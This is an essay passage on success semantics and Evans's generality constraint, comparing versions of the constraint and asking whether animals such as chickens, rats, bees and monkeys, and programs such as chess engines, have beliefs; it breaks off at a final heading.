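# The generality constraint and compositional structure as requirements for animal and machine belief

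## What do success semantics and the generality constraint say?

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what makes a creature's state a belief and what gives that belief its content, or what it is about. On this theory, a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it guides would get the creature what it wants. The generality constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is the principle that anyone who can think one thought about a thing must be able to reuse the parts of that thought in other thoughts.

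Under success semantics, a bird that avoids bad food may count as having beliefs, and so may a machine. The generality constraint is much stricter, and philosophers who accept both have to work out which animals and machines, if any, meet it.

### Ramsey's chicken

Success semantics goes back to a few lines by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore. Ramsey wanted to know what connects the words or images in a person's mind to Caesar and murder when that person judges that Caesar was murdered.

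Ramsey also considered a simpler believer, a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. He allowed that people may say the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. To connect the avoidance to poison in particular, he suggested that the chicken's actions are "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". Avoiding them spares the chicken an illness if they are poisonous, but makes it miss a meal for nothing if they are harmless.

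The suggestion applies to any condition p. If certain actions are useful when p holds and useless when it does not, those actions amount to a belief that p, and the belief is true if p. This account does not require a sentence or a picture in the chicken's head. Ramsey was cautious, however. He thought an exact analysis would be very difficult, and wrote only that one might well hold such a view for "this kind of belief".

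Ramsey's 1927 paper already contains a second account of belief, which covers the beliefs that interested him, those people express in words. His account of the chicken never mentions the parts of a belief, but this one builds each belief out of names. On this account, a person believes that a stands in relation R to b by having names for a, R and b connected in the mind, together with a feeling of belief. The names must also connect in the right way, since a's being to the left of b differs from b's being to the left of a. Ramsey tied this to the doctrine that a sentence gets its meaning from the meanings of its words.

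### Whyte's three definitions

In two papers of 1990 and 1991 the philosopher J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's remark into a general theory. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, calls this a radical change, because Ramsey had offered the idea only for some simple beliefs and Whyte applied it to all of them. The theory has three parts:

- (R) A state is a belief that p when, joined with whatever the agent desires, it tends to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if p were the case.
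- (F) A state is a desire for an outcome O when, joined with whatever the agent believes, it tends to cause behaviour that would bring O about if those beliefs were true.
- (S) A state is a basic desire for O when getting O would make the state stop influencing behaviour, and would also strengthen the agent's tendency to do whatever led to O the next time the state is active.

Suppose Mary believes that the food on her plate is poisoned. Together with her desire to eat the food only if it is safe, this belief causes her to leave it alone. Leaving it gives her what she wants if the food is poisoned, so under R, her belief has the content that the food is poisoned. Under F, the content of her desire is whatever leaving the food would achieve if her belief were true.

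Applying R requires already knowing what the agent's desires are for, and applying F requires already knowing what its beliefs are about. If our only evidence is that a hen pecks at a berry, the hen might want food and believe the berry is food, or it might equally want grit and believe the berry is grit.

Whyte added S, which does not mention belief, to break the circle. Eating cherries makes the desire to eat cherries go away, and it makes a person more likely to repeat whatever got her the cherries. Both halves of the definition are needed, because a hard blow to the stomach would also end the desire but would not make her more likely to repeat whatever led to the blow. Once S determines what the basic desires are for, R can determine the content of the beliefs that guide action on them, and F can then determine what the remaining desires are for.

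Whyte himself saw two difficulties with S. If a friend slips cherries into a woman's handbag without her noticing, her desire to possess cherries is fulfilled, but the desire persists and she learns nothing. And a person who wants only genuine cherries may be satisfied by a good imitation. Whyte responded by counting only what would continue to satisfy the desire however much the agent's perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi replied in 2007 that nobody can say what counts as an improvement without assuming something about what the agent wants. If that is right, the account is circular again.

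There is also a difficulty about R, which Nanay takes from the philosopher Simon Blackburn: an action almost never depends on one belief alone. Someone who goes to fetch the cookies relies on a belief that they are in the cupboard, another that the cupboard is in the kitchen, and another about where the kitchen is. Which of these beliefs gets its content from the success of the trip? The usual answer is to look at many actions together. Write B1 for the belief about the cookies, and A1, A2 and A3 for three actions that rely on it:

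- A1 succeeds if B1, B2 and B3 are true.
- A2 succeeds if B1, B4 and B5 are true.
- A3 succeeds if B1, B6 and B7 are true.

Nanay compares these to simultaneous equations. The content of B1 is whatever must be true for A1 to succeed if B2 and B3 are true, for A2 to succeed if B4 and B5 are true, and so on. The method works only if B1 contributes to different actions. A belief that the cookies are in the cupboard can lead a hungry person to go to the cupboard and a parent to go there with a key. Flexible use is this capacity of one belief to guide different actions when combined with different goals and other beliefs. A chicken with one belief and one response to it supplies only one equation, so the theorist has much less evidence for determining the belief's content.

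People can act on true beliefs and still fail. For example, the cookies are where the person thinks they are, but somebody has locked the cupboard. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way, and that in this case the extra belief is false. Nanay finds this unsatisfactory on either of two readings. If the extra belief is whatever people need to be moved to act, it need not guarantee success, since people often try things that they think merely have a chance of working. If it is defined as whatever would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

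Nanay proposes returning to Ramsey's modest scope and applying the idea only to the states that immediately guide action, which Nanay calls pragmatic representations and does not count as beliefs. One could also keep the theory for beliefs but say that a belief's content is what makes success more likely, not what guarantees it. This version is less exact, but it leaves Ramsey's thought about the chicken largely unchanged.

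### Evans's observation

Evans approached belief through the structure of people's thoughts. Lievers, in *The Structure of Thoughts*, defines a thought as the smallest unit of content that can be true or false. Evans observed that the thought that John is happy shares one element with the thought that Harry is happy and another with the thought that John is sad.

Evans explained this by saying that a person who thinks that John is happy exercises two abilities at once. One is the ability to think of John, which the person would also use to think that John is sad. The other is the ability to think of somebody as happy, which the person would also use to think that Harry is happy. In a passage that Lievers quotes, Evans says that knowing what it is for "a is F" to be true must be "the result of two pieces of knowledge", one about an object and the other about a property.

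The generality constraint follows from taking this seriously. Anyone who can think that a is F must have what Evans calls "the conceptual resources" to think that a is G, for any property G they have a concept of. They must also be able to think that b is F, for any b they can think of.

A person who can think of John and of Harry, and can think of people as happy and as sad, therefore has four thoughts within reach:

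| | happy | sad |
|---|---|---|
| John | John is happy | John is sad |
| Harry | Harry is happy | Harry is sad |

The generality constraint requires that a person who can think about m things and can think of n properties be able to entertain every thought that attributes one of those properties to one of those things. These m + n abilities yield m × n thoughts, so ten abilities of each kind give a hundred thoughts. The person need not believe all hundred, or ever consider most of them. Philosophers disagree about how strictly to read the constraint, and about whether it belongs in a definition of thought or describes how human thought happens to work.

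### Content, concepts and vehicles

The content of a belief is the condition that would make it true. The content of the chicken's belief, for example, is that caterpillars of a certain sort are poisonous. A desire also has content, which is the condition that would fulfil it.

Concepts are what whole thoughts have in common. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, a person who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. There are also concepts of individuals, such as Ursula von der Leyen, so a person can have a concept of John as well as a concept of happiness. Most cognitive scientists now take a concept to be a representation in the brain. Evans preferred to speak of abilities, and the constraint requires only that a concept be a reusable ability to think of a particular thing or of a way for things to be, however a brain or a computer implements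 it.

A vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a content, such as a pattern of activity in a chicken's brain or a line of ink on paper. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, warns against inferring the structure of a content from the structure of its vehicle. A fire alarm is a series of rings, but no single ring stands for a part of the message that there is a fire. Similarly, the typeface of a sentence doesn't affect its meaning. So a complicated state inside an animal is not by itself evidence that the animal's thought has parts.

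When the parts of a representation carry meaning, we can ask whether the system it belongs to is compositional, meaning that the contents of the parts and the way they are combined determine the content of the whole. Systems other than languages can be compositional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives road signs as one example. A red circle with a diagonal bar over a bent arrow forbids a left turn, and a driver who sees the same circle and bar over a truck can work out what that sign forbids. The arrangement of the parts also matters. Shea points out that "man bites dog" is about a bitten dog, whereas the same words rearranged as "dog bites man" are about a bitten man.

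Compositionality is a property of representations, while systematicity is a pattern in what a thinker can do. A systematic thinker who can think some thoughts can also think others built from the same parts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn popularised the term in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the two abilities are "intrinsically connected". Somebody who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrasebook might know one of those sentences without the other, even though both are compositional. Fodor and Pylyshyn also saw "every reason to believe" that systematicity is found throughout animal minds as well as human ones. Experiments can provide evidence about this claim because it concerns what animals can do.

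Recombination occurs on a particular occasion, when a thinker combines concepts it already has into a thought it has not had before. Shea invites readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Anyone with the concepts can think of it at once, even without having seen one, and can go on to wonder what the crab does with its claws. Recombination also differs from flexible use. The parent with the key and the hungry person act differently on the same belief about the cookies, and neither has to form a new thought from its parts to do so.

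A success semanticist treats each belief as a single unknown and works out its content from what the whole state does, so none of the simultaneous equations for the cookies refers to any structure within B1. Evans is concerned with the abilities that go into the state and whether the thinker can use them in other thoughts.

The two approaches can give opposite answers about whether Ramsey's chicken has a belief. The success semanticist considers what the chicken gains by avoiding the caterpillars and credits it with the belief that they are poisonous. Evans would ask whether the chicken can think anything else about those caterpillars, for instance that there are a lot of them under the hedge, and whether it can think of anything else, such as a berry, as poisonous. A chicken that has only learned to turn away from things with a certain look can avoid the poison just as well without being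 able to do either.

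## What exactly does the generality constraint require?

Philosophers have drawn several principles from the few pages in which Evans set out the generality constraint. The weakest requires very little of an animal, and it is doubtful whether humans satisfy the strongest. So before asking whether a bee or a machine meets the constraint, we need to know what Evans argued for and where his wording allows more than one reading.

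### Evans's argument

The constraint rests on Evans's view that thinking is the use of abilities. He describes a thought as "a complex of the exercise of several distinct conceptual abilities" (quoted in Grzankowski 2022, *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*).

Why suppose that somebody who thinks that John is happy and then that Harry is happy is using one ability twice, rather than two similar abilities? Evans discussed a similar question about language in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which yield a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned the hundred sentences separately, while another learned the twenty words and how to join them. Both understand the same sentences. But if the second speaker forgot a name, she would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it, whereas the first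 could forget any one sentence and still understand the other ninety-nine.

The argument about thought is similar. Knowing what it is to be happy helps explain a person's thoughts that John is happy and that Harry is happy, and being able to think of John helps explain the thoughts that John is happy and that John is sad. Anyone who can think of Harry and knows what it is to be sad therefore has everything needed to think that Harry is sad.

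The last step is doubtful. Suppose a person thinks that John and Harry are happy, and that Mary and Anne are tall. There is good reason to say that the person uses the same ability to think of happiness in the thoughts about John and Harry, but it doesn't follow that the person can think that Mary is happy. Someone may speak French and be good at long division, and still be unable to do long division in French. As Grzankowski points out, a thinker needs a general ability to combine whatever it can think of, and the thoughts about John and Harry don't show that the person has one.

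The philosopher Christopher Peacocke closed this gap in *A Study of Concepts* (1992) with a premise about what it is to have a concept. As Lievers explains the reasoning, having the concept of happiness means knowing what it is for any object to be happy. A person who thinks that John is happy knows what it is for something to be happy, and if they can also think of Mary, they know which object Mary is. So they know everything required to know what it would be for Mary to be happy.

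This argument gives full generality only because its premise about concepts already assumes it. Suppose a monkey knows what it is for members of its own troop to be angry but has no idea what it would be for anything else to be angry. By Peacocke's standard, the monkey has no concept of anger. Someone who doubts the constraint will ask why having a concept should require so much.

Evans's own reason concerned thoughts about objects. He held that, at the most fundamental level, thinking of an object involves knowing what distinguishes it from every other object. For a physical thing, that is roughly its kind and its position in space and time. Lievers objects that this takes more sophistication than structured thought seems to need, since a person can pick something out by looking at it without knowing what kind of thing it is. Lievers prefers to start from perception, and borrows the philosopher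 John Campbell's distinction between using an object's colour to single it out and checking whether the object has that colour. This plausibly explains why a thought about a visible thing has two parts, but not how many other thoughts those parts can enter into.

Without the strong premise about concepts, Evans's argument supports only the weaker conclusion that each of a thinker's concepts must appear in more than one thought, and that any missing combination of concepts must have an explanation. If a concept appeared in only one thought, there would be no reason to count it as a separate ability.

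### Abilities or vehicles?

Fodor located the structure of thought in its vehicles. According to his language of thought hypothesis, a person who thinks that John is happy has something like a sentence in her brain, with one part that stands for John and another for happiness. Evans did not want to commit himself to symbols in the head.

The choice matters because a thinker could have structured vehicles without generality. Grzankowski imagines a mental language whose grammar allows the name "Peter" only after the verb. The language contains "Mary loves Peter" but not "Peter loves Mary", and it can still be compositional. Even with a more liberal grammar, the thinker would need some process to access and rearrange the parts. Fodor's followers can add such a grammar and process to their theory, but then they are assuming generality, not explaining it.

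Generality is also possible without structured vehicles. The speaker who learned a hundred sentences one at a time understands every combination of the ten names and ten predicates. She satisfies Evans's principle as stated, but she lacks the shared abilities that were his reason for it. So the fact that a creature can think every combination is not enough to show that its thoughts have parts. We would also want to know whether it had to learn each combination separately.

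Richard Kimberly Heck gives a further argument for reading the constraint in terms of abilities. Psychological laws are supposed to hold for many people. A law that mentioned particular sentences in one person's mental language might be true of nobody else, since we have no reason to think that everyone's brain uses the same code. Grzankowski therefore describes the structure as a set of mental acts: thinking of John, thinking of happiness, and taking happiness to apply to John. Brains could carry out these acts in many ways. On this reading, the constraint leaves open whether a network without separate symbols could satisfy it, though Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that one could.

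Evans exempted some kinds of representation from the constraint. His example is the way the brain works out where a sound comes from. To explain this, scientists credit the brain with representations of the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. Nobody concludes that the same mechanism should be able to represent the speed of light or the distance between two trees.

### What counts as being able to think it?

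In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau argue that Evans's wording amounts to a schema. Slightly simplified, the schema is that if a thinker is *able* to *entertain* a thought, then it is able to entertain *enough of the relevant thoughts* that result from replacing one part of that thought with another. Each italicised phrase needs an interpretation, and different interpretations produce different constraints.

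The thinker need only entertain the new thought, not believe it, but philosophers understand "entertaining" in at least three ways. The most lenient reading requires only that the thinker recognise the thought as well formed, as a speaker recognises a grammatical sentence. Evans required the thinker to know what it would be for the thought to be true. A still stricter reading would require some way of finding out whether it is true. This seems too strict, because we can all think that the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was even, although nobody can check.

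Success semanticists have trouble explaining what it is to entertain a thought, because a thought that somebody merely entertains may not guide any action. The natural solution is to ask what the creature would do if it came to believe the thought. An observer can give an animal evidence that a new thing has a familiar property and watch whether it acts accordingly. This test can show that the animal is able to form the belief, but not whether it could have had the thought without the evidence.

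The word "able" is also unclear. A person who has had a blow to the head may be temporarily unable to think that Harry is sad, and another may find the thought too painful. Neither case should count against the constraint, so philosophers usually add that it holds typically, or in ideal conditions. These qualifications need a limit, because almost any creature could have the thought if its brain had developed quite differently.

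### All the combinations or some of them?

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher, distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the generality constraint in *Invertebrate Concepts Confront the Generality Constraint (and Win)* (2009). On the strong version, if a creature can think that a is F, it must be possible for the creature to combine its concept of a with every other property concept it could have, and its concept of F with every other concept of a thing. The weak version, which Carruthers accepts, requires only that each concept combine with some others.

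The difference is very large. Take someone who can think of four people and four properties:

| | happy | sad | tall | short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | yes | yes | no | no |
| Harry | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mary | no | no | yes | yes |
| Anne | no | no | yes | yes |

Every concept in this table appears in two thoughts, so the person satisfies the weak version with eight of the sixteen possible thoughts. With ten people and ten properties, divided into pairs in the same way, twenty of the hundred possible thoughts would satisfy the weak version, but the strong version would require all hundred.

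Carruthers objects that the strong version would very likely force us to deny thoughts to most or all non-human animals. He had honeybees in mind, which may be unable to connect what they represent inside the hive with what they represent outside it. This objection alone will not persuade someone who is happy to deny that bees think. The better argument for the weak version is that it matches the evidence we use to find parts in a thought. We credit a person with a concept of happiness because one ability helps explain both her thought that John is happy and her thought that Harry is happy. That explanation is no worse if she cannot also think that Mary is happy.

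The weak version, on the other hand, permits some very strange minds. The person in the table can wonder whether John is sad and whether Mary is tall, but she cannot wonder whether Mary is sad. We would naturally say that she only partly understands what sadness is. The constraint could require most combinations instead of all or some, but nobody has a principled way to decide how many are enough.

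Clapp and Duhau observe that shortening the list of relevant combinations makes the constraint easier to satisfy if a thinker must manage all of them, but harder if it must manage only one or two. They also notice a trade-off between how likely a version of the constraint is to be true and how informative it is. If every phrase in the schema is read leniently, the constraint is almost certainly true of any thinker and hardly worth stating, whereas a strict reading of every phrase would make it important, but probably no thinker would satisfy it.

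In *Undetachable Concepts in Non-Human Animals* (2018), the philosopher Laura Danón describes a creature that fits neither version neatly. It can't think of certain things without also thinking that they have a particular property. It might, for example, be unable to think of a snake without thinking of it as dangerous. Its concept of danger can combine freely with others, since it can also think that hawks and dogs are dangerous, but its concept of a snake can't. The creature can think that a snake is dangerous and nearby, but it can't think simply that a snake is nearby, and it can't think that a snake is harmless.

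Such a creature would violate the strong version. Whether it violates the weak one depends on whether "dangerous and nearby" counts as another property that it can attribute to the snake. Either way, its thought about the snake has at least one part that it can use in other thoughts, which is why Danón calls contents like this "semi-structured". Such contents may still guide different actions, since the creature might confront a dangerous animal near its burrow and run from one in the open, so flexible use alone would not reveal the limitation. Evidence that a certain snake is harmless would reveal it, because the creature could not change its mind in response.

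### Is "Julius Caesar is a prime number" a thought?

The strong version also faces a problem with sentences like "Julius Caesar is a prime number", which is grammatical. If a person has concepts of both Caesar and prime numbers, as may well be the case, must that person be able to think that Caesar is prime?

P. F. Strawson, Evans and Peacocke hold that the generality constraint does not require a thinker to be able to form thoughts that involve category mistakes. Evans added in a footnote that the predicates must suit the subjects. Peacocke says that each property concept has a range of things to which it can significantly apply. To know what it is to be prime is to know what it is for a number to be prime, and that knowledge does not determine what it would be for a Roman general to be prime.

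Elisabeth Camp argued against the exemption in *The Generality Constraint and Categorial Restrictions* (2004). Her main point is that sentences which cross categories still have consequences. If Caesar is a prime number, then Caesar is a number, and Brutus stabbed a number. It is hard to see how we could follow this reasoning if the sentence expressed no thought. Camp adds that people rely on such consequences when they interpret metaphors, such as Macbeth's line that life is "but a walking shadow". If these sentences play a part in reasoning, she sees no good reason to deny that they have truth conditions.

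Most people who hear "Caesar is a prime number" will say that it is false because Caesar is not a number. A defender of the exemption can answer that they are only following the grammar, as we might follow an argument about "slithy toves" without knowing what a tove is, but they know what both "Caesar" and "prime number" mean. Camp's argument is therefore stronger, at least about human beings. Grzankowski also sees no reason to rule out the thought that Churchill is prime, other than loyalty to theories such as Peacocke's.

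The exemption makes a bigger difference for animals. If we replace Mary and Anne in the table of four people with a gate and a shed, and "tall" and "short" with "locked" and "unlocked", the pattern of thoughts stays the same. But the missing combinations are now thoughts such as "the gate is sad" and "John is unlocked", and anyone who accepts the exemption will say that the strong version is satisfied. So whether a gap in what an animal can think counts as a failure can depend on where we draw the categories.

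Defenders of an animal's concepts can abuse the exemption for category mistakes by calling every missing combination a category mistake. To prevent this, we have to decide on the categories without looking at what the animal can combine. One clear case is Martin Davies's example, mentioned by Grzankowski, of a creature that can detect a hawk diving on a beetle but not a beetle diving on a hawk. Beetles do not attack hawks, but we can easily say what it would be for one to do so, so the exemption shouldn't cover this combination.

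### Arguments that change versions halfway

Clapp and Duhau use their schema to find fault with several well-known arguments, including one of Fodor's:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. If thought is systematic, it is probably compositional.
3. So human thought is probably compositional.

Compositionality here concerns what would make a thought true, so the second premise is plausible only if being systematic involves knowing what would make the rearranged thoughts true. If people could only recognise the rearranged thoughts as grammatical, that would be no evidence about where truth conditions come from.

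But on that demanding reading, the first premise is doubtful. Clapp and Duhau adapt an example from the philosopher John Searle. We know roughly what it is for Obama to have passed the health care bill, but most of us have no idea what would make "The health care bill passed Obama" true, even though it is just as grammatical. If we weaken the first premise to concern only grammar, it becomes believable again but no longer supports the conclusion.

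They take the point further than they need to by saying that readers don't know the truth conditions of "John loves Mary" either, because readers don't know which John and Mary it is about. Anyone who knows a John and a Mary can have the thought. Fodor could also claim only that thought is compositional for the many rearrangements that people do understand. This conclusion would be narrower, and he would need evidence that people understand the rearranged thoughts, beyond their acceptance of the sentences.

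A similar problem arises when Fodor and Pylyshyn move from language to thought. On Clapp and Duhau's reading, a person's command of a language is systematic if, for every sentence she can recognise as grammatical, she can also recognise all the grammatical rearrangements of its words. Meeting this condition is a real achievement in English, but for thought, the only relevant language is the thinker's own mental one. If that language is just a list of signals without parts, there are no rearrangements for her to miss, so her thought is systematic by this definition even though it has no structure.

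Clapp and Duhau also criticise Heck, who argued in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* (2007) that beliefs satisfy the constraint and visual perceptions do not. A person may see that two neighbouring patches on a colour chart match but be unable to see, in the same direct way, that either matches a patch at the far end. Clapp and Duhau reply that vision and thought probably use different systems of representation. If the visual system cannot express a match between distant patches, they say, that combination is not relevant, and its absence does not violate the constraint.

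Their reply would let every creature satisfy the constraint, a problem they do not discuss. If a combination counts only when the creature's own system can express it, then any combination the creature cannot think is ungrammatical for it and does not count against it. The constraint can exclude a creature only if we fix the relevant combinations independently of its system, by listing the things and properties it can represent and asking which pairings would make sense.

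### Thinking of what is not there

Camp argues in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009) that a thinker with concepts in the full sense must be able to use them without a prompt from its surroundings. She calls this ability stimulus-independence.

Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, explains Camp's distinction between two ways that creatures recombine their concepts. Creatures that Camp calls "passive reactors" do so only when the right stimulus affects them. For any thing and any property that such a creature can represent, there may be a situation that would make it think that the thing has the property, but it can't have the thought until that situation arises. Its thoughts concern what present stimuli indicate, or what would satisfy a present hunger or thirst. Other creatures recombine their concepts spontaneously, and can think that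 a is F whatever is happening around them. Camp believes that humans come close to doing this with all their concepts, and that most other animals do not.

Danón divides each of Camp's two kinds in half. Imagine a monkey with a concept of leopards and concepts of various places:

- With *narrow causal-counterfactual* recombination, it can think that a leopard is in the tree only when it perceives that one is there now.
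- With *broad causal-counterfactual* recombination, fresh tracks can also make it think that a leopard was there earlier.
- With *lean spontaneous* recombination, it can think of the leopard in the tree without any such sign, provided that it has seen one there before or was born with the idea.
- With *robust spontaneous* recombination, it can think of a leopard in the river although it has never come across one there.

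Danón's division separates two questions: whether a thought is prompted and whether it is new. A monkey that sees a leopard in the river for the first time may combine two old concepts in a new thought, even if it could never have done so unprompted. A monkey that sits at home and remembers the leopard in the tree has an unprompted thought, but an old one. Only a monkey with robust spontaneous recombination can have a thought that is both new and unprompted. An experiment that shows animals a new pairing of familiar things tests for novelty, but passive reactors could pass it.

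Philosophers disagree about whether having concepts requires stimulus-independence. Evans's formulation does not mention it, and a creature that only reacts to stimuli could satisfy even the strong version if, for each thought, some stimulus would produce it. Camp defends the extra requirement by pointing to what concepts are useful for. An animal that works out how to reach a goal has to represent a situation that does not yet exist and steps it has not yet taken, which it could not do if its thoughts were always about what was in front of it. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn rejects the requirement. He follows Fodor in treating concepts as a kind of representation, which a creature may have regardless of what it can do with them. Danón replies that having concepts is a matter of degree, so an animal whose thoughts all depend on present stimuli may still have concepts in a weak sense.

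Camp's view also comes in degrees. She distinguishes three grades of concepts, hoping to reconcile cognitive scientists, many of whom think that any representations a creature can systematically reuse are concepts, with philosophers who think that concepts require language. Concepts of the lowest grade are representational abilities that the creature can recombine. For the middle grade, which Camp thinks is the most useful meaning of "concept", the creature must also be able to use many of the combinations when what they represent is absent. For the highest grade, it must also be able to reflect on its own thoughts and the reasons for them. Language helps greatly with that reflection, but Camp argues that an animal without language could reach the middle grade by reasoning about means and ends.

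The main versions of the constraint differ as follows:

| Version | What the thinker must be able to do | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical (Fodor and Pylyshyn, as Clapp and Duhau read them) | Recognise every grammatical rearrangement of a sentence it recognises | Accepting "John loves the girl" as a sentence but not "the girl loves John" |
| Weak (Carruthers) | Combine each of its concepts with some others | Having a concept of danger that applies to snakes and to nothing else |
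| Strong, with category mistakes exempt (Evans, Peacocke) | Form every combination that makes sense | Being able to think that John is sad and that Mary is tall, but not that Mary is sad |
| Strong, with no exemptions (Camp in 2004) | Form every grammatical combination | Having concepts of Caesar and of prime numbers, but being unable to think that Caesar is prime |
| Stimulus-independent (Camp in 2009) | Form many combinations in the absence of what they represent | Being able to think of a leopard in the tree only on seeing it or its tracks |

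## Why ask for more than success semantics already asks?

No version of the generality constraint follows from success semantics. Whyte's definitions give contents to whole beliefs, and a creature could satisfy them without being able to recombine parts of its beliefs into new ones. Philosophers who also require a believer's thoughts to have structure need a further argument. They usually argue from creatures and machines that seem too simple to believe anything, but most of these arguments support only flexible use, a weaker requirement than recombination.

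### Evans's rat

Evans gave one such argument in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, a year before *The Varieties of Reference*. A rat that became sick after eating a food now refuses it. People might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but Evans thought we shouldn't take such talk seriously.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, contrasts the rat with a person. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, as the rat does. But she may also keep it away from her family, or make sure they eat it. She may take a little more each day to build up resistance, a large dose to kill herself, or a smaller one to make herself too ill to meet an obligation. What she does depends on what else she believes and wants. The only relevant desire we can credit to the rat is to avoid distress, so its state can only lead it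 to avoid the food.

Evans concluded that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects", in words that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes, and that other beliefs must mediate its influence on each project. Saying that the rat has a belief therefore adds nothing to saying that the food made it sick and that it now avoids it. Wright imagines a rat that would make us reconsider. It moves some of the food to a rival's feeding place, stops its young from eating it and slips a little into the experimenter's tea. (Only experiments can tell us how flexible real rats are.)

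Ramsey's chicken fails Evans's requirement just as the rat does, so the requirement excludes the believer that success semantics started from. A success semanticist can accept this, because on Whyte's definition R a belief combines with whatever the agent desires, and a state that only ever works with one desire hardly does that. Evans's requirement therefore looks more like a strict reading of R than an addition to it.

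John Campbell objected that some knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, has very few uses. Wright replies that what matters is whether a person's behaviour would change if her other beliefs and desires changed, not how many uses she actually finds for a belief. Someone who knows the plot could use it to pass an exam or spoil the ending for a friend if she wanted to.

Evans was really arguing against the idea that speakers believe the rules that give their words meaning. A speaker uses this information only to speak and understand. In a passage that *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) reproduces, Evans calls such a state "inferentially insulated" from the speaker's other thoughts, and infers that the speaker need not have the concepts we use to describe it. So he did connect flexible use with concepts, but he argued only that we have no reason to suppose an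 insulated state is made up of concepts. It doesn't follow that every state that isn't insulated must be made up of them.

In the encyclopedia's example, Susie believes that a pot of soup is laced with cyanide. She might refuse the soup, keep her friends from eating it or serve it to her enemies. Even if her belief were a single brain state, with no part for the soup and no part for cyanide, that state could still lead to any of these actions. So we can't tell from her behaviour with the soup whether she could also wonder if there is cyanide in the bread.

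Evans could make a better argument from the fact that beliefs also produce other beliefs. Susie believes that the soup contains cyanide and that her friends are about to eat the soup, so she infers that they are about to eat cyanide. The inference works because both beliefs are about the soup. If her beliefs had no parts, her brain would seem to need a separate connection for this inference, and another for the same inference about bread. People reason this way even about foods they have just discovered, which is good evidence that human beliefs have reusable parts. But this is evidence only about human beliefs, and a state without parts might still be a belief.

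Martin Davies defended a closer link between inference and concepts. Stephen Stich had argued in 1978 that beliefs differ from the states that only help to produce them, such as those that store features of the retinal image. Beliefs are accessible to consciousness, and they are inferentially integrated, meaning that they combine with many other beliefs in reasoning. Davies, drawing on Evans, added that beliefs have conceptual content, and claimed that Stich's two marks depend on this one. If Davies is right, any state flexible enough to be a belief also involves concepts. Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, rejects this dependence and doubts that any of the three marks separates beliefs from those other states in a principled way. The version of Susie whose belief has no parts supports Skidelsky's rejection of the dependence, at least if a concept has to be a reusable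 ability, because her belief can enter into plenty of reasoning about the soup without giving her a thought about anything else.

### A program that only plays chess

In *Artificial Moral Patients*, Nye and Yoldas (2021) ask what an AI system would have to be like for people to owe it moral duties, such as a duty not to harm it. They argue that it would need mental states, and that only "systematically flexible" systems have them.

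Nye and Yoldas's main example is a chess program. We can explain its moves by saying that it wants to win and expects to capture a piece, and they accept that this may describe a real pattern in its play. But they deny that the program's states are determinately about pieces, capturing or winning. A person's representation of a piece being moved has elements that the person also uses to think about other things, such as moving a chair. The program's states do nothing outside chess, and we describe them in chess terms only because we built the program, or use it, to play chess.

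The problem is easier to see in a simpler game. Two players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the winner is the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15. We can arrange the numbers like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three of these numbers do. So the number game has the same structure as noughts and crosses, and a program that plays one perfectly can play the other perfectly with a different display. Suppose one of the program's states switches on when its opponent takes 5, which is also the centre square. The program's play can't settle whether that state is about a number or a place, because the same replies are good in both games. A child who plays noughts and crosses can also rub out the cross in the middle or put a thumb over it. These actions succeed only if there is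 a cross in the middle of the page, so they give us a reason to say the child's belief is about a place.

Nye and Yoldas build their requirement on Whyte's theory. On their view, a true believer has representations and goals that can combine with a wide variety of others in the way R, F and S describe. They say there are "excellent reasons" to think that at least all vertebrates, cephalopods, and big-brained arthropods such as crustaceans, bees and spiders meet this requirement. They thought it extremely unlikely that any AI system of 2021 met it, because those systems had a narrow range of tasks.

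They cite other research on the animals but describe no experiments. Their reason is that these animals' representations and goals can cause different kinds of behaviour depending on which other representations and goals the animals come to have. A spider could use its representations flexibly in this way and still be unable to separate a thought into its parts.

The chess program is the opposite case. A conventional program records which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, stands on each of the 64 squares, and it can evaluate positions that have never occurred in any game. Within chess, its representations recombine about as freely as possible. Even the strong version of the generality constraint does not obviously exclude it. The program has no representation of prices, so the constraint doesn't require it to think that a bishop is expensive. Nye and Yoldas deny that this program has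 beliefs, so they need a requirement other than recombination to rule it out.

They do mention parts, saying it is plausible that a state represents a piece being moved partly because it has elements that can combine with other representations and goals away from chess. But their official requirement is only that representations and goals interact flexibly, and the child's case suggests that this is enough to solve their problem. Even if the child's belief that there is a cross in the middle were one state without parts, the wider range of actions, which includes rubbing the cross out and covering it, would still show that the belief was about a place.

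Nye and Yoldas give us a reason to look for variety in what a state can do, but they also leave open how much is needed. A spider's life is narrow compared with a person's, and a chess program could gain a second or third game without coming much closer to having beliefs.

### When one action depends on many beliefs

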